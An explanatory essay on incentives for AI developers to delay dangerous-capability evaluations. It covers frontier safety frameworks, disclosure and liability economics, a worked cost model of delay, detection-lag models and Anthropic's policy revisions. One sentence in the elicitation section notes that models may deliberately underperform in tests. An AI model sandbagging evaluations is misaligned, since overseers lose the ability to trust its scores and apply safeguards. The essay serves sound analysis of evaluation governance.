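# Incentives to delay dangerous-capability evaluations when a threshold triggers obligations

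## How capability thresholds trigger obligations, and where a delay can occur

Companies that build the most capable AI models run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test for abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or automating attacks on computer networks. Under many companies' own safety policies, and under some laws, a company that finds such an ability must tighten security around the model, limit who can use it and, in some cases, halt further development. Meeting these obligations takes money and time. The company usually also decides when to run the test and when to reach a conclusion about the result, so it may benefit from testing later, concluding later or leaving the question open.

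Strategic delay means timing or postponing a test, a decision or its publication to put off the duty that follows. The incentive is clear from the rules themselves, but showing that a company acted on it requires evidence about motives, which outsiders seldom have.

### The if-then promise

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests its most capable models for severe risks and what it does about the results. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its a Frontier Safety Framework. Painter (2025) writes in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* that his organisation METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that designs evaluations, developed the idea with a few advisers in early 2023. Anthropic published the first framework that September. At a summit in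 Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies committed to writing one, and four more joined later.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the same twelve. METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories that had not published one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. Publication was voluntary at first, but a California law, SB 53, has required it of large developers since 1 January 2026, as Anthropic explained in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025).

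The central promise in most frameworks is conditional. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, gave its general form in a 2024 primer: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." X is a capability threshold, a described level of ability that triggers extra safeguards or duties. The developer also promises to delay the model's release or development if the safeguards will not be ready in time.

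The primer's example is a model whose coaching could give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. Its developer may offer the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to extract that advice. The developer must also protect the model's weights (its numerical parameters) so that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to get them, because anyone with a copy can train the model to stop refusing. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy the model or even store it. People who disagree about the speed of AI progress can still agree on such a promise, since those who think the ability is decades off expect to do little beyond running the tests. If they are wrong, meeting the conditions can take far more resources. Painter recounts that a company of thirty people worried it might have to halt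 its research and move the entire team to security.

In the Carnegie wording, the duty depends on what a model can do, but in frameworks in use it tends to depend on what the developer has found. Amazon, for example, commits to applying its safeguards "upon determining" that a model has reached a threshold. A determination is the formal decision about whether a model has crossed a threshold, as distinct from the test results behind it. The detection lag is the time between a model crossing a threshold and the determination that it has, whatever the cause. During the lag, the model has the dangerous ability and the safeguards may be missing, but the company may not have broken any rule.

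Most of the twelve frameworks cover chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and some form of autonomous behaviour, such as automated AI research. All twelve provide for safeguards on deployment, and eleven provide for the security of model weights. Fewer include the provisions that govern timing. METR found capability thresholds in nine, a schedule or frequency for evaluations in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA had no stated frequency, so an outsider would have had little basis for calling one of their tests late. By mid-2026 five of the largest developers had published or updated fuller frameworks, though according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) these still sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority.

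### From a training run to a duty

A developer first decides which training runs need testing. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on AI developers' practices by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some companies assess a model only if its training compute reaches a set minimum or it has specialised abilities. Models that staff expect to stay well below the frontier are typically exempt too. The company alone controls this step, so it could delay testing by labelling a major run a minor update, or by letting researchers keep using a strong intermediate version without ever naming it a release candidate.

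The company then has to test the model on a schedule it wrote itself. Naver aims to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if performance has grown sixfold. Microsoft runs a light test at several stages of development and at least every six months. Magic, which builds coding models, promised a full programme of dangerous-capability evaluations once a model scored above 50% on a public coding benchmark at the end of a training run. A company could delay a test by choosing a measure of growth that stays below the threshold. It could also tie the test to public release and deploy the model internally in the meantime.

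Because tests come at intervals, some developers plan to act before a model reaches the capability threshold. They set an early-warning threshold, a lower line whose crossing calls for closer testing or preparation. The planned margin between the early warning and the capability threshold, in compute, time or test score, is the safety buffer. How wide it must be follows from the schedule. Suppose that successive versions of a model pass the early-warning threshold the day after a test. The company notices at the next test, an interval I later. Closer testing then takes T, the determination D and the preparation of safeguards S. In this worst case the safeguards will be ready in time only if the buffer B, measured in time, satisfies

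B ≥ I + T + D + S

A company that tests every six months with a six-month buffer may have used up the whole buffer before the closer testing begins. Postponing any step adds to the time the buffer has to cover.

A model's test score depends on elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or extra training to bring out the most the model can do. OpenAI treats any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what users may later get out of a model. Good elicitation takes time. The Frontier Model Forum allows days for automated comparisons with earlier models, and a few days to a couple of weeks for tests of the specific skills that stand between a novice and a weapon. Controlled trials with human participants may take too many resources to run for every model. Management sets the testing team's staff, computing budget and start date, so a company that wanted to postpone could start a slow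 trial late. Models may also deliberately underperform in tests, which makes a low score harder to trust.

A delay can also occur after testing, when developers interpret the scores. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) argues that experts who look at the results should agree on whether the model has exceeded a threshold, and that developers should define the threshold while designing the test, before there is a score to dispute. If developers leave the definition open, they can always cite the results as a reason for more study.

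As models have improved, there has been more room for such disputes. Most tests use tasks easier than the real one, so failing them is reassuring but passing them proves little. Painter says METR had trouble finding tasks that models would fail. Its staff built AI research tasks meant to take a human expert eight hours, and models did roughly as well as the humans had in their first two hours. He expected models to master even tasks of that length before long. Once a model passes every test, its developer can no longer argue that it lacks the capability to be dangerous, but the results don't show that it is dangerous either. The company's own experts then decide how quickly to proceed, and a request for another study could reflect either scientific caution or strategic delay.

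Someone must then decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum reports that most developers keep testers separate from the teams that build the model, and that some also keep them separate from the people who make this decision. The decision-makers typically have the authority to balance competing priorities within the company, presumably including the launch schedule. If the framework sets no deadline, they can leave the question open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that in 2025 several developers applied heightened safeguards when they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold. Applying safeguards early makes a late decision much less dangerous, but any duty that depends on the formal finding is still delayed.

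Some safeguards must be ready before a model is released, and others while it is still in development. A developer can delay obligations that begin at release by keeping the release small. The Frontier Model Forum describes limited deployments, to outside testers or trusted partners, that run while assessments are still unfinished. The risk is typically low when the developer controls access, but the developer also decides what counts as "limited".

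The last step is publication. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries of its risk assessments before or when it deploys a new model. If the company withholds the model, it can also withhold the summaries, and few people outside the company will know how long the detection lag was.

### Four kinds of trigger

A trigger is the event that starts a duty, such as crossing a training-compute threshold, reaching a calendar date, releasing a model or determining that it has a certain capability. A developer has far more control over the timing of some triggers than others.

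Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, leaves little room for dispute. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) notes that developers can measure it easily and forecast it early, but recommends it only as a first filter because it is a very imperfect proxy for risk. The European Union's AI Act applies stricter requirements to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A developer can plan a training run to stay under such a threshold, but once the run has exceeded it, waiting does not change the figure. Some frameworks instead use effective compute, which is training compute adjusted by the developer's estimate of gains in algorithmic efficiency.

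A developer can't postpone a calendar deadline unless the rule lets it choose the date. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months. SB 53 requires summaries of the risks from internal use every three months, "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies. A developer can also meet a deadline with a cursory test unless the rule sets a standard for testing, as the Code does.

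The developer can choose any release date, but the model brings in no revenue until then. Release is therefore a fairly robust trigger for public products but a poor one for internal deployment, because a model used internally may never be released.

A determination of capability is the easiest of the four triggers to delay, because it is the developer's own judgement. If the model is already in use, the developer loses no sales by waiting, so a duty that starts with a finding can discourage the developer from making one. Under many frameworks, a date or a planned release triggers a test, but only a determination triggers the stronger safeguards. A developer can therefore run every test on time and still make the determination years late.

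### Delay without strategy

A long detection lag alone is weak evidence that a company delayed on purpose. Nobody can run the decisive experiment, in which amateurs try to build and release a real weapon with a model's help, and the Carnegie Endowment primer notes that even safe approximations take significant calendar time. Staff are also scarce, since some companies reach the frontier with fewer than thirty employees and the harder tests may require outside specialists. Better elicitation can reveal an ability in a model that was tested honestly a year earlier, in which case the lag is long because the testers kept working. Haste also has risks. Gekker and colleagues warn that an overly strict evaluation can needlessly restrict a useful model and weaken trust in the next warning.

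A pattern of delays would be stronger evidence of deliberate delay than a single late test. For example, tests might run late more often when their results are likely to trigger burdensome obligations, or a company might finish testing before a launch but not sign off on whether the model crossed a threshold until afterwards. An outsider would need planned dates, draft results and meeting minutes to detect such a pattern. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that, as of February 2026, there were no standardised external audits of compliance with developers' safety frameworks, and few outside assessments of any kind.

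### Substitutes for delay

A developer can escape a duty without delaying anything by keeping the threshold vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses the twelve published frameworks and concludes that vague commitments make it difficult to determine whether companies have kept them. A company that adopted the best practice of all its peers would score 54% on the assessment's scale, three times the median.

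Weak elicitation has a similar effect to delay, because a test run on time but with little effort to draw out the model's capabilities yields a low score and triggers no obligation. METR found that only seven of the twelve frameworks commit to full elicitation. Koessler and colleagues raise the related concern that thresholds based on estimated risk may give companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates.

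A developer can also redefine the threshold or drop it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's treatment of cyberattacks. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy said that cyberattack abilities could pose serious risks but that the exact threshold and safeguards were not yet clear. Version 3.0 removed the category without settling the question, though Anthropic continued to test for the abilities. Revision is normal in a young field, and all twelve frameworks provide for it. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023. When a threshold changes between two tests, it is hard to tell whether a model would have crossed the old one.

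The last substitute is to keep the threshold but weaken the duty it triggers. The early proposals that Painter helped to develop allowed a developer to continue past its own limits if it judged that other companies' models already posed an intolerable risk, provided that it notified the authorities and argued for state intervention. He wanted the terms of this exception spelled out. Security may be the duty most at risk of being weakened. In a study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), companies had kept their earlier voluntary promises best on measures such as watermarking and worst on protecting model weights. Anterola and colleagues add that weakening can spread, because a company that adopts a weaker or less verifiable trigger pressures its competitors to match it.

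## Why a duty that starts with a finding can discourage the finding

A seller that must report whatever it learns about a product's risks may choose to learn less. Economists studied this problem for consumer goods in the 1980s and 1990s, and much of their reasoning applies to AI developers whose obligations begin with a finding that a model has crossed a capability threshold.

### Testing when results must be disclosed

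In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) modeled a seller who can test a product for free, and more easily than customers can. They found, paradoxically, that "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose."

A duty to publish test results can discourage testing because it changes how customers interpret silence. If the law lets sellers keep results private, customers who know that testing is free will assume that a silent seller has something to hide. Sellers of good products therefore publish. Customers then think worse of the remaining silent sellers, so the best of those publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst stay silent. If the law instead requires sellers to publish whatever they find, customers will infer that a silent seller has no result and treat its product as average. A seller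 who would rather be thought average than risk a bad result can therefore skip the test.

In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) model firms that each sell a different product and can pay to learn its expected harm. The cost of testing varies from firm to firm. A firm that tests can prove the result to customers, who bear the harm themselves, but customers can't tell whether a silent firm has tested. Unravelling therefore stops partway, because a firm with bad results can stay silent and be taken for one that never tested.

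To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a product's expected harm is equally likely to be $2 or $6 a unit. If customers expect harm of x dollars a unit, the firm makes a profit of (10 − x)²/4 million dollars, a formula that follows from a straight-line demand curve and zero production costs. The firm makes $16 million if customers know the harm is $2, $4 million if they know it is $6, and $9 million if they expect the average of $4.

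Under mandatory disclosure, a firm that tests makes $16 million or $4 million, an average of $10 million. A firm that doesn't test makes $9 million. The test is worth $1 million because it lets the firm set its price to match the actual risk.

Suppose disclosure is voluntary and four of every six firms pay for the test. Two of the four get bad results and keep quiet, as do the two that didn't test. Customers expect a silent firm to cause $5 of harm, the average for that group, so it makes $6.25 million. A firm that tests makes $16 million half the time and $6.25 million otherwise, or about $11.1 million on average. That is about $4.9 million more than it would make without testing, which is what the test is now worth. A firm would therefore pay $3 million for the test only if it could keep a bad result to itself.

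Polinsky and Shavell prove that testing is always worth more to a firm under voluntary disclosure than under mandatory disclosure. When disclosure is voluntary, a firm that tests can withhold bad results, and a firm that doesn't test loses sales because customers suspect it of withholding them. Voluntary disclosure leads to more tests and makes more good results public, but customers also buy some dangerous products that they would have avoided under mandatory disclosure, so either rule can be better overall. A government that could perfectly control how much firms test should also require disclosure, but actual testing laws give it much less control than that. For example, American rules make manufacturers test bicycle brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and they don't require any test of how long the brake cables last.

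A frontier safety framework can discourage testing more than a disclosure rule does. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a bad result costs the firm some sales, but the firm still gains a little from testing on average. The duties triggered by a finding of dangerous capability can cost a developer far more, so it can expect a net loss from testing. Customers also have less reason to avoid a developer that doesn't disclose results, since most victims of a biological attack would be people who never bought the model.

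### Liability for harm

When the victims are strangers, lawsuits can give firms some of the incentive to investigate that customers provide in a market. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, asked whether the threat of liability would lead firms to investigate the dangers they create. According to Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, he assumed that firms care only about their average costs and have no insurance. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was, and Shavell found that it will investigate exactly as much as is best for society. Under a negligence rule, the firm pays only if its precautions fell short of a legal standard, and how much it investigates depends on how courts define that standard.

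In another example with invented figures, an activity has a 20% chance of causing an accident, which is equally likely to do no damage or $100 million of damage. Safeguards costing $10 million would cut the chance of an accident to 5%. A firm that hasn't tested expects an accident to do $50 million of damage on average, so the safeguards would prevent $7.5 million of expected damage and aren't worth buying. If a test showed that an accident would do $100 million of damage, the safeguards would prevent $15 million of expected damage and would be worth buying.

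A strictly liable firm that doesn't test expects to pay $10 million in damages. If it tests, half the time it finds no danger and pays nothing. The other half of the time, it buys the safeguards and expects to pay $15 million in total, including damages, so its average cost is $7.5 million. Testing saves both the firm and society $2.5 million, before subtracting the price of the test.

Now suppose that courts judge a firm only by what it knew. A firm that didn't test had no reason to buy safeguards, so it isn't negligent and pays nothing. A firm that tests must buy them half the time, so testing costs it $5 million on average, even though society still gains $2.5 million from the test.

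A duty that begins with a determination can likewise discourage a firm from making that determination. Courts can correct this by also asking whether the firm should have tested, a kind of rule Shavell considered. A negligence rule can also encourage too much investigation. Kaplow and Shavell argued in 1992 that because firms that meet the standard escape liability altogether, they may have more reason to investigate than is socially desirable.

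Insurance weakens these incentives. A firm that tests before it buys insurance will face a high premium if the result is bad, while a firm that doesn't test pays the average premium and avoids that risk. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that a firm can therefore be better off not knowing, even under strict liability, although knowing the risk still helps it choose precautions. Their results extend to regulatory fines but not to sanctions that nobody can insure against, such as an order to withdraw a model. They also assume that the firm is rich enough to pay for the worst accident. An AI company might not be, and others would then bear part of the risk even under strict liability.

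### A worked example of postponement

The same reasoning shows when a developer gains by postponing a dangerous-capability evaluation for a month. Suppose the model is already in use, inside the company or outside it, and let

- p be the chance that the test would find the threshold crossed
- c be the monthly cost of the duty that would follow
- h be the developer's own expected monthly loss from running such a model without safeguards
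- q be the chance that someone discovers the lateness
- F be the monthly penalty in that case
- r be any monthly cost of lateness that doesn't depend on the result.

Waiting saves the developer the cost of the duty, but only if the test would have found a crossing, so the expected saving is pc. The losses h and qF also arise only in that case. A month's delay pays if

pc > p(h + qF) + r

Suppose, with invented figures, that p = 0.3, c = $50 million, h = $5 million, q = 0.1, F = $20 million and r = 0. By waiting, the developer expects to save $15 million and lose $2.1 million, for an expected net gain of $12.9 million.

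| Change from the base figures | Gain from a month's delay |
|---|---|
| None | $12.9 million |
| h rises to $25 million | $6.9 million |
| h rises to $60 million | −$3.6 million |
| q rises to 0.5 | $10.5 million |
| q rises to 1 | $7.5 million |
| q rises to 1 and F to $50 million | −$1.5 million |
| r rises to $5 million | $7.9 million |
| r rises to $15 million | −$2.1 million |

Waiting is profitable for the developer unless h, which counts only the developer's own losses, exceeds $48 million. If running the model without safeguards did $60 million of expected damage to other people each month, delay would be bad for society but still profitable for the company. Strict liability would correct this by adding that damage to h, provided the company could pay.

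Better detection does little on its own, because a $20 million penalty leaves the developer better off for being late even if someone is certain to discover the lateness. With a one-in-ten chance of discovery, the penalty would have to exceed $450 million a month. Polinsky and Shavell assume that a government can at least sometimes find out what a firm knows, because it can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath, but that a private auditor can't. The penalty may also be small for a voluntary framework. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) observed in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* that developers faced no explicit consequences for breaking such commitments.

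A cost that doesn't depend on the result, such as r, deters waiting much more than F does. Adding $1 million to r cuts the gain from waiting by the full $1 million, whereas adding $1 million to F cuts it by only $30,000. But with r at $5 million and the other base figures unchanged, waiting pays only if p is above about 0.12, so a developer that is nearly sure its model is safe will test on time, while one that expects a bad result will still wait. A modest charge for lateness would therefore stop the harmless delays first, and the remaining late tests would be more worrying.

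The calculation changes once the developer has seen a positive result. It knows what the test would find, so p is 1, and postponing the determination gains it $43 million a month on the same figures. But there is also a written record, and more people know about the result, so discovery is more likely and the penalty would probably be larger. If q rose to 0.5 and F to $100 million, waiting would lose the developer $5 million a month.

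The cost c must be a recurring one, such as lost sales to customers whom the safeguards exclude. If the company must eventually build a $120 million secure data centre, delaying it by a month saves only the interest, about $1 million at 10% a year. A duty to halt a profitable model therefore gives the company a stronger reason to wait than a large construction bill does. The company also avoids recurring costs if it replaces the model before making a determination, at least until it has to test the replacement.

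### Pressures to test on time

A developer has its own reasons to test promptly, and they can outweigh the incentives to delay in the base case. Most basically, it needs to know what a model can do before deciding whether to release it, with what safeguards and at what price. Bajtelsmit and Thistle, drawing on Kaplow's earlier work, note that information can improve a decision only if it arrives beforehand. A company that finds a dangerous ability after launch may have to withdraw the product and rebuild its safeguards while customers wait. This is a strong reason to run some test before a public release, but a weaker reason to make a formal determination, because executives can act on the scores without one. It is also little reason to test models that the company uses only internally.

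Many of the people who make these decisions also fear the harm itself. An executive who thinks a model could help someone kill thousands of people may value avoiding a month without safeguards at far more than $5 million. This makes h larger than an estimate based on the company's accounts. But the motive depends on what the executive believes, and beliefs are easiest to adjust when the model hasn't been tested.

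Staff who run evaluations know the planned dates and the draft results. They can object, resign or speak to a regulator or journalist, which raises the chance of discovery. If a company relies on researchers who joined because they care about safety, some of them may leave over a suspicious delay, whether or not the model proves dangerous. In the worked example, that loss belongs in r.

Customers can strengthen or weaken a developer's incentive to test for dangerous capabilities. A bank that builds services on a model may want evidence that criminals can't easily use the same model to attack it. Polinsky and Shavell show that a strictly liable firm may even want to publish bad news, because customers who take precautions have fewer accidents, and the firm pays for those accidents. But safeguards block some legitimate requests, so a biology laboratory may prefer the model without them.

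Reputation may be a weaker check than it should be in principle, because outsiders may not read silence as a bad sign. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in a laboratory game, described in Public Citizen's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is*, in which one player could disclose information to another. Players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and how much they withheld depended strongly on what they believed about the receivers. The receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. Enterprise customers and governments may be harder to fool than players in a simple game, but they also have more to interpret, since a missing determination could mean a bad result, unfinished research or an undefined threshold.

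In *No news is good news*, Marinovic and Varas (2016) studied firms whose value changes over time and that risk lawsuits if they conceal bad news about it. The risk of being sued discourages firms from volunteering good news, because once investors expect firms to report bad news, they find silence reassuring and a firm has less need to announce good news. Marinovic and Varas conclude that stricter law can be an efficient way to get firms to disclose information, particularly when it is commercially sensitive. But that result concerns what firms disclose after they learn it. A law that punishes concealment but doesn't require testing could still leave a developer better off not knowing what its model can do.

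### Lags without bad intent

A long detection lag can arise even if nobody wants one. Bova and colleagues modeled mathematically how quickly a set of tests will detect that AI systems have become dangerous. They place danger on a single scale and assume that testers can rank their tests by the level of danger each can detect. Each part of the scale has a sensitivity, which is how likely the tests are to detect danger at that level. Testers estimate danger as the highest level they have detected. The model has no false alarms, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

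If the sensitivity is a constant k, and the model has moved a distance d past the threshold, then the chance that testers have still not noticed is

e^(−kd)

When AI has advanced one unit beyond the threshold, the chance that testers have missed the crossing is 61% with a sensitivity of 0.5 and 14% with a sensitivity of 2. The units measure progress in dangerous ability, so when AI is advancing quickly, the same lag takes less calendar time and leaves less time to respond.

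Bova and colleagues illustrate this on a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5 and danger rising by one unit each period. They compare two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other. On average, the more sensitive set detects that danger has crossed the threshold after half a period, and the less sensitive set after one and a half. The less sensitive set also has just under a 10% chance of missing the crossing altogether.

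In a further scenario, evaluators lack the resources to build tests for more severe dangers, so sensitivity drops sharply above level 6. The better tests miss the threshold crossing about 10% of the time and the weaker ones 40%. If the threshold itself lies in the poorly tested range, both sets miss it more than 80% of the time. The figures are purely illustrative, but they show why developers need difficult tests before models can pass them.

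Making the tests less sensitive also lowers their average lag, from 1.5 periods to 1.27, because the average includes only crossings that testers eventually detect, and more crossings now go undetected. A developer's record of past lags could look good for the same reason.

Poor tests can also make a developer more likely to test on time, because they lower p, the chance of a finding, and so reduce what the developer gains by waiting. If weak elicitation cuts p from 0.3 to 0.1 in the worked example, the gain from a month's delay falls from $12.9 million to $4.3 million. Testing on time is therefore only modest evidence of good faith unless outsiders also know how hard the testers tried.

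Bova and colleagues list obstacles to good testing, including competition, which draws money and staff towards faster releases, and motivated reasoning. Under a tight deadline, developers may dismiss an early warning as a false alarm and then work to justify dismissing it. The company then treats the model as safe even though the tests worked quickly. Such a case is hard to classify as either an honest mistake or strategic delay, because the people involved may have sincerely believed what was convenient.

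Theory can't establish that any developer has delayed. The worked example identifies when waiting would be profitable, but an outsider rarely knows c or h, and a company may choose not to wait even when it would profit. The detection model produces the same late findings without any motive to delay. Economists have measured firms avoiding regulatory thresholds in other industries, which makes the incentive more credible but doesn't show what an AI company did.

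### Rules for developers who know more than the regulator

Regulators may still be able to design rules that work without proof of motive. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, ask when a regulator can keep non-compliant AI providers out of a market without also driving out compliant ones. The regulator sees only a limited sample of a model's behavior, not its training data or weights, so the result depends partly on chance.

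One proposed solution makes providers bet on their own compliance. A provider pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence that caps its price according to how the model performs in the regulator's sample. If the fee is $10 million, for instance, the regulator might design licences that earn a compliant provider $12 million on average and a non-compliant one at most $8 million. A provider that knows its model is non-compliant will then choose not to enter.

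Singh and colleagues prove that such a scheme can exist only if the set of non-compliant results is closed and convex. Convexity means that a random mixture of two non-compliant models must also count as non-compliant. Many sensible rules fail this condition. Suppose a regulator forbids any model that solves more than 50% of a set of biological weapons tasks or more than 50% of a set of cyberattack tasks. One model solves 80% of the biological tasks and 10% of the cyber tasks, and another does the reverse, so both break the rule. If the provider sends each request to one of the two at random, the combined service solves 45% of each set and passes, even though users can repeat a request until it reaches the model that is dangerous in that area.

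The same problem can affect any checklist, even when each item on it would be enforceable alone. The regulator can forbid all such mixtures, but that also excludes some compliant providers whose results look the same. Singh and colleagues tested their scheme on fairness and on models that rely on misleading features of their data, but not on dangerous capabilities.

The scheme helps with the timing of evaluations because it makes the developer the one who loses when evidence is missing. As with any duty tied to release, a developer that must produce results before it can sell a model loses revenue while it waits. In the worked example, this lost revenue makes r large, which would remove the gain from delay at most plausible figures. The theorem concerns a provider that already knows how its model behaves and is deciding whether to enter a market, so it doesn't cover internal deployment.

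## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to February 2026

Anthropic's repeated public revisions to its framework show how a developer sets and then changes its own testing deadlines. In the first version, the company fixed the interval between tests and promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. By February 2026 it had doubled the interval, replaced its safety buffer with informal forecasts and withdrawn the promise to pause. It gave reasons for each change, some of them good. But Holden Karnofsky, who led the last revision, wrote that the old rules had put enormous pressure on the company to find that its models lacked dangerous abilities.

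### The schedule in version 1.0

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the American government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. When version 1.0 of the policy took effect on 19 September, the company placed its then-current model, Claude 2, at ASL-2. Models at that level showed early signs of dangerous abilities but weren't reliable enough to add much risk. A model would need ASL-3 safeguards if access to it substantially raised the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, or if it passed half of a set of tasks testing for early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help.

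Anthropic had to test a model for the next level's abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during training. It also had to test every three months, because fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) and better tools can make a model more capable without a new training run. It planned to track effective compute with measures such as how well a model predicts text.

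Anthropic aimed for a safety buffer of sixfold effective compute. Suppose a model passes the early-warning threshold just after a test. By the next test it may have used up a factor of four, which leaves

6 ÷ 4 = 1.5

before it reaches the capability threshold. Anthropic later estimated that the effective compute of leading models grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that pace they would cover the remaining factor of 1.5 in about six weeks, and a single large training run could cover it sooner. Closer testing, a decision and new safeguards would not always fit into that time, so the scheme depended on the company's willingness to stop.

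If a test gave a warning and the next level's security measures were ready, Anthropic would apply them and continue training. If they weren't ready, it would pause training and investigate whether the test had been too strict. If it had, the company would write new tests and, with the board's approval, update the policy before resuming. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the security measures were in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down its weights, and senior executives would decide whether to delete them. If the company discovered that weak elicitation had hidden the abilities of a model already on sale, it would stop supplying that model to new customers.

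Anthropic could therefore lose research time and sales after a positive finding. To prepare, the company promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. But the quickest way to end a pause was to conclude that the test had been too strict, and the evaluation protocol didn't specify who would decide that. A Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, had to report to the board every quarter and list any failures.

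### From three months to six

On 15 October 2024, Anthropic replaced this system with version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which kept the fourfold compute trigger but doubled the time interval. Version 2.0 also required the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to read a report on the tests and decide whether the company had shown that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold. Before deploying the model, they had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy.

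Versions 2.1 and 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in March and May 2025, did not change the schedule or the decision-makers.

| | Version 1.0 | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute trigger | 4x effective compute | 4x effective compute |
| Time trigger | Every three months | Six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements |
| Safety buffer | 6x effective compute | No fixed size; informal forecasts |
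| Time allowed for testing and decision | None stated | Ideally about a month |
| Who makes the determination | Not named | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |

Version 2.0 also changed how Anthropic had to treat unclear evidence. If it couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. This removes most of the benefit of leaving the question open, because an inconclusive result brings the same duties as a positive finding. But the rule doesn't address tests that are never run, and it gives executives who want to avoid the duties a reason to accept thin evidence that a model is below the threshold.

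The duties became easier to meet. Under version 2.2, if Anthropic didn't have ASL-3 safeguards ready, it could use simpler interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. It expected to withdraw a model or delete its weights only rarely. Until ASL-3 security was in place, it would still pause the training of any new model at least as capable as the one that required the safeguards.

The same revision removed one automatic trigger for ASL-3 safeguards. A model that passed the autonomy tests would instead prompt further tests and faster preparation, which in effect made the threshold an early warning. In the changelog to version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company explains that it had set this threshold as a stopgap and later decided that such abilities didn't justify ASL-3.

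On the day it introduced version 2.0, Anthropic also reported on how well it had kept to version 1.0. The review, which Anthropic (2026) still keeps on its page of policy updates, lists four shortcomings:

- The latest round of tests finished three days after the three-month interval.
- Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
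- Staff hadn't designed the tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer. They relied on observation and rough predictions, because nobody could yet predict the buffer with confidence.
- The company replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage might have required.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. It said that the three extra days had let its teams improve their elicitation, and that a six-month interval would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. According to the changelog, the three-month cycle had forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones and over work on better methods. This argument is serious because a rushed test can leave a falsely reassuring result on file until the next round.

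A sceptic would reply that Anthropic had run only three days late and didn't need another three months. It could have hired more evaluators, or allowed itself short extensions and published the reasons for them. The longer interval is also certain to increase the worst-case detection lag, but it may not lead to better tests.

In version 2.2, Anthropic informally estimated that improvements made after the main training run were worth a threefold increase in effective compute each year, or a factor of about 1.3 in three months and 1.7 in six. By a rough calculation, under the old three-month interval, a model just short of the fourfold compute trigger when the time limit arrived could be about 5.3 times ahead of the last model tested, just within a sixfold buffer. Under the new six-month interval, it could be about 6.9 times ahead, which would exceed that buffer.

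Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in the same revision, saying the science of evaluations wasn't mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. That may well be true, but uncertainty about the buffer's size is usually a reason to test more often, unless more frequent tests would be much worse.

Being three days late is weak evidence of strategic delay. Anthropic still held all its models to the ASL-2 standard in October 2024, so the lateness did not postpone any obligations, and the company disclosed it voluntarily. The missing elicitation is more troubling because it could have lowered the scores behind that classification. Anthropic thought this risk was low, but it was reviewing its own work.

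### The promise to define ASL-4

In version 1.0, Anthropic promised to define safety levels one level ahead of its models. Before first training an ASL-3 model, it would define the capabilities that would require ASL-4 and the tests that would give warning of them. At the time, it offered only guesses about those capabilities, such as a model becoming the main source of national security risk in a major area.

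A company that waits to define a threshold until it has a model close to it may be tempted to draw the line just above that model, and the promise guarded against this. The promise also added to the burden of reaching ASL-3, because Anthropic couldn't continue training past that point until it had written the definitions.

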